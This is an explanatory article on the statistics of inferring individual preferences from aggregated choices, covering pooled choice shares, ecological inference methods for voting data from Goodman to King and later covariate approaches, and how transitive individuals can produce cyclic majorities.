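# Reading individual preferences from the choices of a population, and when it fails

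## What it means to treat a population as one chooser

Researchers in economics, psychology, marketing and political science study choice by recording what people pick, such as a snack, a gamble, a health plan or a candidate. From these observed choices they infer a preference, which is a ranking of the options. Researchers usually want to know the preference because it helps them predict choices the person has not yet faced. Working out one person's preferences takes many observations of that person, so researchers often add up the choices of a whole sample and interpret the total as if one typical person had made every choice. This does no harm in some settings, but in others it yields a preference that nobody in the sample holds.

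### One share, three populations

Suppose each person in a sample chooses once between A and B, and 60 percent pick A. The economist Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that two different populations fit this result: one in which 60 percent of people always pick A and 40 percent always pick B, and one in which everyone picks A with probability 0.6 every time. Mixtures also fit. If 30 percent always pick A, 10 percent always pick B, and the remaining 60 percent toss a fair coin, half of the coin-tossers pick A, which again brings the total to 60 percent.

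A choice share is the fraction of a population that picks an option, here 60 percent. A choice probability is the chance that one person picks the option when the same choice is repeated. The share is always the average of the individual probabilities, so a 60 percent share can come from probabilities that are all ones and zeros, all 0.6, or any other mix that averages 0.6. Heterogeneity means stable differences between people in their preferences or in how they choose. The fixed-taste population has a great deal of it, and the waverers have none.

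The forecast for a stranger drawn at random is 60 percent in every case, so the difference is easy to miss. The forecasts differ when they are about a particular person who has already chosen.

| Population | Chance of A next time, for someone who picked A | Chance of A next time, for someone who picked B | Share of people who switch between two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
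| Identical waverers | 60% | 60% | 48% |
| Mixture with coin-tossers | 75% | 37.5% | 30% |

Of the people in the mixture who picked A, half always pick A and half choose by coin toss and happened to get A. The chance that someone in this group picks A again is therefore halfway between 100 and 50 percent, or 75 percent.

The econometricians de Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, give the general rule behind the table. Write *p* for a person's probability of picking A, and score each choice as 1 for A and 0 for B. The variance of the scores, which measures their spread, then splits into two parts:

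variance of choices = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

The average of *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much individuals waver, and the variance of *p* measures how much they differ from one another. In any population with a 60 percent share, the two add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. All of this comes from differences between people if their tastes are fixed, and all of it comes from wavering if they waver identically. In the mixture, 0.15 comes from wavering and 0.09 from differences. Observing one choice per person gives only the sum. Observing two under the same conditions separates the parts, because the share of people who switch is exactly twice the wavering part. This assumes that each person's probability stays the same between rounds and that the first choice doesn't influence the second, as it would if someone stuck with A out of habit.

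The sensible default is to assume that a population mixes stable differences in taste with wavering by individuals, though a single choice share does not determine the proportions. Strzalecki, in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, describes the fraction of choices that people reverse on repeated trials as substantial, whether minutes or days separate the trials. De Paula and Tamer add that survey respondents asked how likely they are to enter an occupation or buy a service often answer with a probability strictly between 0 and 100 percent. Both findings count against purely fixed tastes. A population of identical waverers is no more plausible, because people plainly differ in what they like.

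Theorists have long used the same mathematics for both extremes, which adds to the confusion because two papers can share a formula and make incompatible claims about individual people. *Repeated Choice* distinguishes a "population interpretation" of choice frequencies, in which variation comes from unobserved differences between people, from one in which a single person faces the same problem repeatedly. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) adopts the single-person reading and contrasts it with discrete choice theory, the branch of economics that models selection from a list of options. In that theory, the same functions describe a population whose members each choose without randomness.

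### What pooling throws away

Pooled data are choices from many people counted together, without a record of who made which. In addition to the loss just described for a single question, pooling the answers to two questions hides which answers came from the same person. Suppose 60 percent of the sample picks A over B and 60 percent picks C over D. These percentages describe the marginal distributions, which give the frequency of each answer separately. The joint distribution gives how often people choose each combination of answers. The people who picked both A and C could make up anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of the sample without changing the pooled counts.

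This matters because theories of choice mostly concern combinations of one person's choices. Transitivity, for example, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Three answers from three different people can neither satisfy nor violate it. The same goes for expected utility theory, the classical account of choice under risk. According to the theory, a person assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

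In *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang show that the same marginals can be consistent with very different numbers of people violating a theory. They take a pair of problems from the 1979 paper in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky challenged expected utility theory. The first problem offers lotteries A and B, and the second offers C and D. Someone who maximises expected utility either prefers A to B and C to D, or prefers B to A and D to C. In the data, 82 percent chose B and 83 percent chose C. Choosing both violates the theory, but the marginals don't determine how many people did so. If the two minorities overlap as much as possible, 17 percent chose both A and D, which is also a violation, and 99 percent violated the theory in total. If the minorities do not overlap at all, 18 percent chose A with C and 17 percent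 chose B with D, both of which the theory allows, and the total falls to 65 percent. The marginals therefore support the weak conclusion that most people violated the theory on this pair, but leave open whether it fits about a third of the population or almost nobody.

### The heuristic and its two errors

The population-as-individual heuristic is the assumption that a property of pooled choices is also a property of the people who made them. Writers often make this assumption in how they word a result, as when they report that most choices went to A and conclude that "people prefer A". McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, showed claims of this kind to 588 laypeople and 244 researchers. Most respondents understood the claims to describe most of a study's participants, and most thought a claim should do so if it is meant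 to support a theory about individual minds.

Regenwetter and Robinson (2017), in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research*, examine shortcuts for inferring preferences from choices. One is to count the choices that agree with a theory across all participants and problems. Another is to compare what most people chose in each problem with the pattern the theory predicts. They call these shortcuts heuristics and find two old logical errors in them.

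Sweeping generalisation means assuming that what is true of a whole is true of each of its parts. Someone who sees A's 60 percent share and concludes that each person leans mildly towards A makes this error if tastes are in fact fixed. In that case, six people in ten always want A and the other four never do.

Composition is the step in the opposite direction, from the parts to the whole. Each member of the fixed-taste population is perfectly predictable, but the next stranger's choice can still only be predicted with 60/40 odds. The parts can also be separate facts about a population, combined into one imaginary person. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with figures from the US census. The most common race is white, women slightly outnumber men, most people are between 18 and 65, the mean journey to work takes about 27 minutes and the median household income is a little over $60,000.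 Each figure may be correct, but a company that designed its products for a white woman of working age with that commute and income would be designing for a tiny fraction of the country. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* applies the same warning to political science, where respondents choose between candidates or policies that differ in several attributes at once. Researchers estimate an average effect for each attribute, and the paper advises against treating the full set of averages as a description of a "typical" respondent.

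A larger sample corrects neither error. If ten million people each choose once between A and B, the share choosing A becomes precise to several decimal places, but all three populations in the table still fit it. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* makes the general point that the artefacts exist in the population itself, so replications and high-quality data neither detect nor repair them. It also notes that researchers still routinely fit theories of individual decision making to pooled data.

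### Why researchers pool anyway

The simplest reason is that each person makes too few choices. To estimate one person's choice probabilities over ten options, an experimenter has to cover 45 pairs. Repeating each pair twenty times takes 900 decisions, and by the end the participant is bored or answering from memory. Si says such data are rarely feasible to collect. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* notes that participants in experimental psychology usually respond only once to each item, which leaves researchers little data to work with unless they aggregate. It is also much easier to ask a thousand people one question than to ask one person a thousand. In other cases the individual records exist but the analyst never sees them. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) lists privacy protection, anonymisation and the scale of the data among the causes.

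Some researchers also defend pooling on principle. In an exchange over the work of Regenwetter and colleagues, the commentator Scheibehenne argued that predictions become more reliable when the analyst treats individual differences as error and relies on medians and group averages. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang respond in *Reply to Commentaries* with the example of a fair die, whose mean and median are both 3.5. A forecaster who predicts 3.5 "give or take some noise" will be wrong on every roll. Averaging recovers a shared preference if people depart from it only at random, but if their preferences differ, it removes the individual preferences that the researcher set out to measure. Having the same people choose again would help to show which is the case, because those with different preferences would return to their earlier answers, while those who had departed at random from a shared preference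 would move back towards it.

Other questions concern only the total. A shopkeeper ordering stock needs to know how many customers will buy A, but not which ones. Scientific findings can also be about totals. For example, people choose differently when they read a description of a gamble than when they learn its odds by sampling outcomes. Hertwig and Pleskac, in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap*, cite an analysis of more than 40,000 trials. In problems that offered a risky option and a safe one, the two conditions differed by about 20 percentage points in how often participants took the option with the higher average payoff. This finding is about shares of choices, so it holds under any theory of how individuals choose.

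Early researchers explained pooled choices by inferring that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience. This is a claim about how individuals think, and Hertwig and Pleskac accept that inferring it from pooled choices is risky. But they hold that simplifications and even false generalisations are indispensable to science. In this case the inference held up. Regenwetter and Robinson reanalysed early data sets with a method that allows for differences between people, modelled both conditions together, and found strong evidence for the reversal in weighting. Because it took this more careful analysis to establish the conclusion, the episode supports treating a population as one chooser much more as a way of generating hypotheses than as a way of testing them.

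### When the inference is safe

Whether pooling is safe depends first on whether the question is about the total or about individuals. At a livestock show in 1906, the statistician Francis Galton collected a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox. The average was 1,197 pounds, which was exactly right. That average tells us what the ox weighed, but it is a poor guide to what the visitors believed. McManus and colleagues report that guesses ranged from below 1,000 pounds to above 1,400, and that only one person wrote down 1,197.

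If the question is about individuals, the next step is to check whether the property still holds after adding or averaging. A few properties hold for a population exactly when they hold for every member. For example, a population's share for B is zero exactly when each member's probability of picking B is zero. Most properties do not carry over this way. De Paula and Tamer imagine a subsidy that raises one person's chance of taking up a programme from 20 to 50 percent and another's from 70 to 75 percent. In a population with equal numbers of both types, take-up rises from 45 to 62.5 percent. A budget office can rely on that 17.5-point rise, but it understates the subsidy's effect on half the population, which is 30 points, and overstates the effect on the other half, which is 5 points.

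The known failures take several forms. In the ecological fallacy, an analyst wrongly assumes that a relation between group totals also holds between individuals. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when every voter's preferences are transitive. The most common answers to a series of questions can form a pattern that no respondent gave. An averaged curve can have a shape that no individual's curve has, and pooled histories can suggest habit where there is none. When people's tastes differ, the population can substitute one option for another in ways that look like an oddity in each person's taste. Related problems arise when AI developers train a reward model, which scores a system's outputs, on comparisons pooled from many people, and when evaluators compare an AI agent's choices with human averages. Where agents react to one another, an observer can mistake a response to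 someone else's behaviour for a preference.

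## What group totals can and cannot say about individuals

Officials publish how many voters of each racial group live in a district and how many votes each candidate won there, but the ballot is secret, so nobody can see how the members of each group voted. Estimating what individuals did from totals for the groups they belong to is called ecological inference. Expert witnesses in the United States use it in cases under the Voting Rights Act, which often depend on whether racial groups vote differently. Economists face a similar problem when they have regional market shares but no record of who bought what.

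### Robinson's correlations

Sociologists in the 1920s and 1930s often studied individuals by correlating percentages for areas. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. If areas with more members of some group also had more delinquency, researchers tended to infer that members of that group were more likely to be delinquent. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson tested this practice on 1930 US census figures for 97 million people aged ten or over. He correlated illiteracy with race and with foreign birth across individuals, across the 48 states, and across the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions.

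| Illiteracy correlated with | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Race and illiteracy are positively correlated both across individuals and across areas, but the correlation across areas is several times stronger. About 16 percent of Black people and 3 percent of white people were illiterate. For foreign birth, the correlation changes sign. About 10 percent of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3 percent of native-born people, yet places with more immigrants had less illiteracy.

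The reversal comes from where immigrants settled, which was mostly in states where the native-born were more literate. Suppose immigrants make up 20 percent of one state, where 10 percent of them and 1 percent of natives cannot read. In another state they make up only 2 percent, and 12 percent of them and 6 percent of natives cannot read. Immigrants are the less literate group in both places, but overall illiteracy is 2.8 percent in the state with many immigrants and 6.1 percent in the state with few. (A recalculation in 2011 found errors in Robinson's state data and put the state figure for foreign birth at −0.46, which leaves the reversal standing.)

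Robinson also gave the general relation between the two kinds of correlation. Let *r* be the correlation across individuals, *r*ₑ the correlation across areas, and *r*ᵥ the average correlation among people who live in the same area. Let *h* and *k* measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each of the two traits clusters by area. His equation can then take this form:

*r* = *hk* · *r*ₑ + √(1 − *h*²) · √(1 − *k*²) · *r*ᵥ

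The part with *r*ₑ reflects where people live, and the part with *r*ᵥ reflects how neighbours differ from one another. In the foreign-birth data these parts have opposite signs, and the second is larger. An analyst who has only area percentages can calculate everything on the right-hand side except *r*ᵥ, and so cannot calculate *r*. The equation also explains why the divisions show stronger correlations than the states. Merging small areas into large ones makes each area more mixed, so *h* and *k* fall and *r*ₑ usually grows.

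Robinson concluded that correlations across areas cannot substitute for correlations across individuals. The two are equal only if the relation is at least as strong among neighbours as in the whole population, and he claimed that this never happens. That claim is false for his own foreign-birth figures, where *r*ₑ is negative and *r* is positive, which requires *r*ᵥ to be larger than *r*. But his practical advice holds without the claim, because the correlations agree only if *r*ᵥ takes one particular value, and area data give no reason to expect it.

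### One district, one equation

Courts and political scientists usually want to know what share of a group voted for a candidate, which is simpler than a correlation. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, of whom 600 belong to the group and 700 voted for the candidate. In a table of group membership by vote, the totals along the edges are public, but the four cells inside are not.

| | Voted for the candidate | Did not | Total |
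|---|---|---|---|
| Group members | ? | ? | 600 |
| Everyone else | ? | ? | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Write *X* for the group's share of the voters (0.6) and *T* for the candidate's share of the vote (0.7). Let *b* be the candidate's support within the group and *w* the support among everyone else. The candidate's votes come either from the group or from the rest, so

*T* = *bX* + *w*(1 − *X*)

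For this district, 0.7 = 0.6*b* + 0.4*w*, which is one equation with two unknowns. It holds if the group and the others both gave the candidate 70 percent, but also if the group gave 90 percent and the others 40. Adding districts does not help by itself, because each new district adds one equation and two unknowns.

The equation still rules a good deal out. Solving it for *b* gives *b* = (*T* − *w*(1 − *X*))/*X*, which falls as *w* rises. The smallest possible *b* therefore comes with *w* = 1 and the largest with *w* = 0. Since *b* is itself a share and has to stay between 0 and 1, the limits are

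max(0, (*T* − (1 − *X*))/*X*) ≤ *b* ≤ min(1, *T*/*X*)

Duncan and Davis first noted these bounds in 1953. With *X* = 0.6 and *T* = 0.7, the lower limit is (0.7 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.5. The upper formula gives 1.17, so the upper limit is 1. Counting voters gives the same lower limit. The 400 voters outside the group can account for at most 400 of the 700 votes, so at least 300 of the group's 600 members voted for the candidate. The same reasoning puts *w* between 0.25 and 1. It also produced the range of 65 to 99 percent for violations of expected utility in the pair of laboratory choices that Regenwetter and colleagues examined.

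These bounds require no assumptions about behaviour, but their usefulness depends on the district. If everyone belongs to the group, *b* equals *T*. If the group makes up a tenth of the voters and the candidate gets half the vote, *b* could be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds tend to be least informative for small and scattered minorities, whose votes are often the ones in dispute.

A modest assumption can narrow these bounds. Elzayn, Ho and Morton (2025) work out what follows if the analyst assumes only the direction of a difference, either between groups in the same neighbourhood or within a group across neighbourhoods of different make-up. They apply the approach to Covid-19 vaccination among Republicans and Democrats, using county data. In the district above, assuming that the group supports the candidate at least as strongly as the others do would raise the lower limit for *b* from 0.5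 to 0.7. Jiang and King (2018) instead narrow the bounds with statistical rules, which they checked on data sets covering some 2.4 million geographic units. The bounds shrank by about 45 percent on average and still contained the true value more than 97 percent of the time, but these figures cover only the data sets that fitted the rules.

### Drawing a line through the districts

To get a single figure instead of a range, an analyst must assume something about how districts resemble one another. The oldest method is the regression that the statistician Leo Goodman described in 1953. It allows *b* and *w* to vary from district to district but requires that, on average, neither depends on *X*. Group members must support the candidate at the same average rate whether they make up a large or small share of their district, and the same must be true of non-members, though their rate can differ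 from the group's. If this holds, the equation for a district describes a straight line, *T* = *w* + (*b* − *w*)*X*, plus random scatter. The analyst plots *T* against *X* for all districts, fits a line, and reads its height at *X* = 0 to get *w* and at *X* = 1 to get *b*.

The assumption fails, for example, when the candidate wins 80 percent of the group's votes in each of three equal-sized districts, but other voters support the candidate more in districts where the group is larger.

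| *X* | True *b* | True *w* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

The analyst sees only *X* and *T*. The three points lie exactly on the line *T* = 0.14 + 0.9*X*, which reaches 1.04 at *X* = 1, so Goodman's regression estimates the group's support at 104 percent. It estimates support among the others at 14 percent, when the true figure across the three districts is 30, because it attributes some of their votes to the group.

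An analyst can at least tell that something is wrong when the estimate is impossible. If the group's true support were 60 percent in every district, the vote shares would be 0.28, 0.42 and 0.56, and the line would reach 0.84 at *X* = 1. That estimate is also 24 points too high, but it looks plausible. A close fit does not show that the estimate is right, since the line passes through every point in both versions. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) criticises analysts for offering R², the usual measure of fit, as validation, and calls such values meaningless.

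*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives an example from the 1968 presidential election, when George Wallace ran as a segregationist. In North Carolina, Wallace did better in counties where more of the population was Black. A line fitted to those county results implies that Black voters favoured him more than other voters did. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3 percent of Black respondents who said they had voted reported voting for Wallace. His support came from white voters, and in North Carolina it was strongest among white voters in counties with many Black residents. In South Carolina, he tended to do worse in counties where more of the population was Black.

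The neighbourhood model, a rival to Goodman's regression, makes nearly the opposite assumption. It treats everyone in a precinct, the smallest unit that reports votes, as behaving alike whatever their group, so that *b* = *w* = *T*. Groups then differ only because they live in different places. Freedman, Klein and Everett proposed the model after a voting-rights suit against Los Angeles County that went to trial in 1989. They argued that the data did not support the assumptions of Goodman's regression and that the neighbourhood model fitted better. The two methods led to quite different conclusions about how people had voted. The researchers had consulted for the county's lawyers, and a model in which neighbours of different ethnicity vote alike helps a defendant accused of diluting a minority's vote. That does not make their criticism of Goodman's regression wrong, but a court that adopted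 the neighbourhood model would be assuming an answer to much of what it had to decide.

### King's method and its critics

In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), the political scientist Gary King combined the Duncan–Davis bounds with the regression approach. Each district's equation can be drawn as a straight line across a square with *b* along one side and *w* along the other, both running from 0 to 1. The line slopes downward because raising *b* requires lowering *w*. For the district with *X* = 0.6 and *T* = 0.7, it runs from *b* = 0.5, *w* = 1 to *b* = 1, *w* = 0.25. The true pair lies somewhere on this line, and the two ends give the bounds on *b* and *w*.

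King next assumes that the true pairs of all the districts come from one bell-shaped distribution over the square, cut off at the edges. The method finds the centre, the spread in each direction, and the correlation between *b* and *w* that best account for the observed vote shares. For each district, it then keeps only the slice of the distribution that lies along the district's line. The slice's average is the estimate for the district, and the slice's width indicates the uncertainty. The estimate for the whole area is the average of the district estimates, weighted by the number of group members in each district.

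Suppose the fitted distribution centres on *b* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.3. A district with *X* = 0.6 should then give the candidate 60 percent, but the actual figure is 70. The method splits the extra ten points between the groups. With equal spreads and no correlation, and ignoring the cut-offs at 0 and 1, it estimates about 92 percent support in the group and 38 percent among the others. If the fitted distribution had almost no spread in *b*, the group would stay at 80 percent and the others would rise to 55. Both answers fit the district's total, and the choice between them depends on the shape of the distribution of *b* and *w* pairs, which nobody has observed.

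King's estimates always stay within the bounds, so they never put a group's support for a candidate at 104 percent. His method also produces estimates for individual districts, which Goodman's regression does not. But the basic version still assumes that *b* and *w* are independent of *X*. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that Goodman's regression needs the same assumption, so a violation biases both. They simulated 20 precincts in which the assumption held and the group's true support was about 51 percent, and both methods estimated it to within half a point. They then added one precinct where the group made up 90 percent of voters and supported the candidate unanimously. True support rose to 53 percent, but the regression estimate overshot it by more than 40 points, and King's was not much closer.

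*On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, a 1998 review of King's book by Freedman, Klein and colleagues, tried his method on data for which the true answers were known. It reported that King's estimates were far off and close to those of Goodman's regression, that the neighbourhood model was more accurate than either, and that King's diagnostic checks were unreliable. *Iff the Assumption Fits…* adds that the assumptions of King's basic model often do not suit aggregate data. His extended version can correct some of the problems, but the paper finds it hard to apply in most cases.

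King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the reviewers had misunderstood the earlier literature, his approach and their own analyses. He also objected that they had refused requests from him and the journal's editor to share their data and software. In *Rejoinder to King* (2009), the reviewers answered that they had run his program, downloaded from his website. They accepted that the method works when its assumptions hold, but said that users could not tell from its diagnostics when they do. Geographers raised a separate concern, that neighbouring districts resemble one another. King responded in *Isolating Spatial Autocorrelation, Aggregation Bias, and Distributional Violations in Ecological Inference* that his critics Anselin and Cho had left the information in the bounds out of their simulations, and that this invalidated their results.

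King had a point about the bounds. They are the only certain part of his method, so a test that omits them does not test his method. But the critics were right on the main issue, because although the bounds limit how wrong an estimate can be, where they are wide the estimate comes from the assumed distribution. The neighbourhood model's success in the reviewers' test data doesn't show that it works in general, because it does well only where neighbours from different groups happen to vote alike.

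### Adding what else is known about a district

Kuriwaki and McCartan argue that the long debate over distributions drew attention away from ordinary confounding, in which some third factor affects both who lives in a district and how they vote. They relax Goodman's assumption so that it has to hold only among similar districts. For example, among districts with the same income, age profile and distance from a city, the group's share of the voters and the number of voters should not help predict average *b* or *w*. They call this condition coarsening at random, by analogy with the statistics of missing data.

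Under this condition the analyst can let *b* and *w* each depend on the measured characteristics, or covariates. The regression includes every covariate twice, once multiplied by *X* and once by 1 − *X*. The analyst then uses the fitted equation to predict the vote in each district as if all its voters belonged to the group, with the covariates unchanged, and averages the predictions, weighting each district by its number of group members. The two-by-two equation guarantees that the vote is linear in *X* once the covariates are fixed, so only the shape of the covariates' effects is unknown. Kuriwaki and McCartan's software, seine, allows these effects to be curved and adds a correction that keeps the estimate sound if either of two parts of the model is wrong, but not if both are.

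They tested several methods on North Carolina's voter file, which lists the race and party registration of each of 5.1 million people. They totalled the records within each of 2,465 precincts, ran the methods on the totals and compared the results with the individual records. According to the records, 19.5 percent of white voters and 73.8 percent of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method gave a gap of 72 points. Adding covariates with seine reduced the error by 6 points. Its estimate of white Democratic registration was 17.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 15.9 to 19.1, just below the true figure. Its estimate for Hispanic voters was accurate, while the estimate from Goodman's regression was too low and the one from King's method too high. Every method overstated Democratic registration among Black voters by roughly 10 to 20 points.

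All the methods made this error because Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more Democratic than Black voters in mixed ones. The heavily Black precincts lie at the far end of the plot and have the most influence on where the line reaches *X* = 1. A widely used method from Rosen and colleagues, which models vote counts, also gave an estimate for Black Democrats that was off by more than 40 points when the analysts treated Libertarians, 0.6 percent of registrants, as a separate category.

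Kuriwaki and McCartan ran a similar check on ticket splitting, which means voting for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for the House of Representatives. Anonymous ballot records from 2020 gave them the true rates in 63 congressional districts. Of the people who voted for a major-party presidential candidate, 5.2 percent split their ticket, and the methods generally underestimated splitting. In part of Wisconsin's 8th district, 16 percent of Biden's voters chose the Republican incumbent, Mike Gallagher. Goodman's regression estimated that 9 percent of Biden's voters and 102 percent of Trump's voters had chosen Gallagher. Each presidential candidate's voters split their tickets least in precincts where nearly everyone voted for that candidate. Covariates improved the estimates only modestly, and the older Thomsen model, which uses no covariates, had the smallest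 average error.

Analysts can also control for only so much. For the Wallace vote, Kuriwaki and McCartan consider controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. White voters in counties with a similar history of slavery plausibly felt much the same about Wallace, whatever the Black share of the population at the time of the vote. But the 1860 figure predicts that Black share so well that controlling for it leaves hardly any variation for estimating a slope.

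Individual records can provide more detailed information about voters even when their votes are secret. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a case study of Los Angeles, uses a method that Fishman and Rosenman published in 2024. The method gives each voter a probability of choosing a candidate, based on details such as predicted race and whether the person lives in multifamily housing, and adjusts the weight on each detail until the implied totals match the precinct counts as well as possible. The study reports that the calculation reliably settles on an answer, but this isn't evidence that the answer is true. The weights are the same in every precinct, so two people with identical details have the same probability wherever they live. The North Carolina data show how that can go wrong if the details do not capture the neighbourhood.

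### What no set of totals can test

Every pair of *b* and *w* on a district's line reproduces the district's total exactly, so an analyst could choose any point on each line and still match the published returns. The chosen points could make *b* rise with *X* across districts, fall with *X*, or equal *w* everywhere, as in the neighbourhood model. An analyst therefore cannot confirm from the returns alone that support within a group is unrelated to the group's share of the district, either in general or among districts with the same covariates. Nor can the analyst confirm that neighbours of different groups vote alike, or that the pairs follow King's bell shape.

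Group totals can sometimes provide evidence against an assumption. If a regression on many districts gives a figure outside the Duncan–Davis bounds, Goodman's assumption has probably failed. The neighbourhood model cannot in general hold both for precincts and for the counties they make up. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* argues that regression can also test for a dependence on *X*, provided that the coefficients vary randomly between districts. A curved plot would be one sign of it. But if *b* and *w* rise with *X* at the same rate, the plot is still straight, because the curvature depends only on the difference between the two rates. A straight plot is therefore possible even when Goodman's assumption is clearly violated.

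Analysts can still estimate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn a result. Kuriwaki and McCartan use a formula that bounds the bias according to how strongly the missing factor relates to the vote and to the make-up of districts. To judge how much bias is plausible, they calculate how much would result from leaving out each covariate they do have. For the Wallace vote, their estimate of the difference between white and other voters had the wrong sign, and omitting a county's state could bias it by nearly 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. In North Carolina, leaving out any one covariate would add less than 10 points of bias to their estimate of the registration gap between Black and white voters, which is already about 10 points too high. They remain confident that the gap exists, since they cannot think of an omitted factor strong enough to reduce it to zero. They have no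 such confidence in a ticket-splitting estimate of one percentage point, which a modest confounder could change substantially.

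## Consistent people, inconsistent majorities

Experimenters do not face a secret ballot, but they often pool participants' answers when they report results. Majorities in the pooled results can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A even though every participant ranks the options consistently. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and it is now called the Condorcet paradox.

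### Three rankings and a cycle

Suppose a sample consists of three equal groups, which rank the options from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB.

| Ranking | Choice between A and B | Choice between B and C | Choice between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Majority | A (two thirds) | B (two thirds) | C (two thirds) |

Every participant in this sample fits a theory in which people give each option a utility and choose the higher one. But a researcher who saw only the bottom row would report that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity. Someone with those preferences would have no favourite, because they would always like another option better. The result would also seem to refute every utility theory of this kind, since A's utility cannot be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. *Behavioural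 social choice*, by Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, gives an example in which three imaginary participants all choose between gambles in line with prospect theory, while the majority choices perfectly match a rival theory that none of them follows.

### Two tests for a table of percentages

P(AB) is the probability that A is chosen when the options are A and B. In pooled data this is the share of choices that go to A, and in one person's repeated choices it is that person's probability of choosing A. Weak stochastic transitivity requires majorities to be transitive, so if P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least 1/2, P(AC) must be too. In the example, P(AB) and P(BC) are 2/3 but P(AC) is 1/3, so the condition fails.

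The triangle inequality uses the sizes of the percentages as well as which side of one half they fall on:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

The inequality holds for any one person with a fixed ranking, for whom each probability is either 0 or 1. If this person prefers A to B and B to C, transitivity requires them to prefer A to C, so the left-hand side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Without both of the first two preferences, the left-hand side is at most 1. For a mixture of rankings, the left-hand side is an average of these individual values, so it is also at most 1. The Condorcet example satisfies the inequality exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

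The inequality must hold however the analyst labels the options. If participants must always pick one option from each pair, P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA) must therefore lie between 1 and 2. With up to five options, if the inequality holds for every set of three, some mixture of rankings could have produced the table. With six or more, the table must also meet further conditions.

A table can also pass weak stochastic transitivity and fail the triangle inequality. If 90 percent choose A over B, 90 percent choose B over C and 70 percent choose A over C, every majority agrees with the ranking ABC, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. At most 10 percent of people prefer B to A and at most 10 percent prefer C to B, so at least 80 percent prefer both A to B and B to C. They should all choose A over C, but only 70 percent of people do. Of all possible combinations of percentages for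 three options, three quarters satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and two thirds satisfy the triangle inequality, so the triangle inequality is the stricter test overall, even though it allows majority cycles.

If each person's preferences are fixed, a large enough violation of the triangle inequality in pooled data shows that some people have cyclic preferences. Suppose 80 percent choose A over B, 80 percent B over C, and 80 percent C over A. These shares sum to 2.4, so people hold an average of 2.4 of the three preferences. A person with a ranking can hold at most two, while someone with cyclic preferences can hold all three, so at least 40 percent of the sample must have cyclic preferences.

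Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Two thirds of a population might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, while the other third have all three preferences reversed. Nobody in this population would have transitive preferences, but the pooled percentages would be the same as in the Condorcet example. The psychologist Birnbaum (2011) used a nearly identical case in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* to argue that neither test can establish whether individuals are consistent.

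### One person as a mixture

Collecting many choices from each participant and analysing each person's choices separately does not remove the problem, because a person's ranking can change from one occasion to the next. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student, Jim, who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places on campus to meet. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times each.

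Jim's adviser always picks the place closer to where she has just taught. She teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, beside the library on Wednesdays and across from the coffee shop on Fridays. Her rankings on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB, the same as those of the three groups, so her totals also cycle. Jim suspects that she is irrational, but her ranking is transitive each time she chooses.

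A person's circumstances and state of mind vary during an experiment in ways that are not obvious. A mixture model represents this by giving the person a probability of being in each of several states, each with a transitive ranking. The mathematics is the same as for a population of people with fixed rankings, so a cycle in one person's choice totals does not by itself show that the person ever had a cyclic preference.

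### Tversky's gambles

*Risky decision making* (2016) traces the point about mixtures to Kenneth May's 1954 paper on intransitivity and the aggregation of preference patterns. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober place May's study in a tradition where researchers typically have many respondents make each comparison once, then count the cycles. The counts can mislead. If someone orders 102 items perfectly except for one reversed pair, the reversal creates one cycle when the two items are two places apart and 100 cycles when they are at opposite ends.

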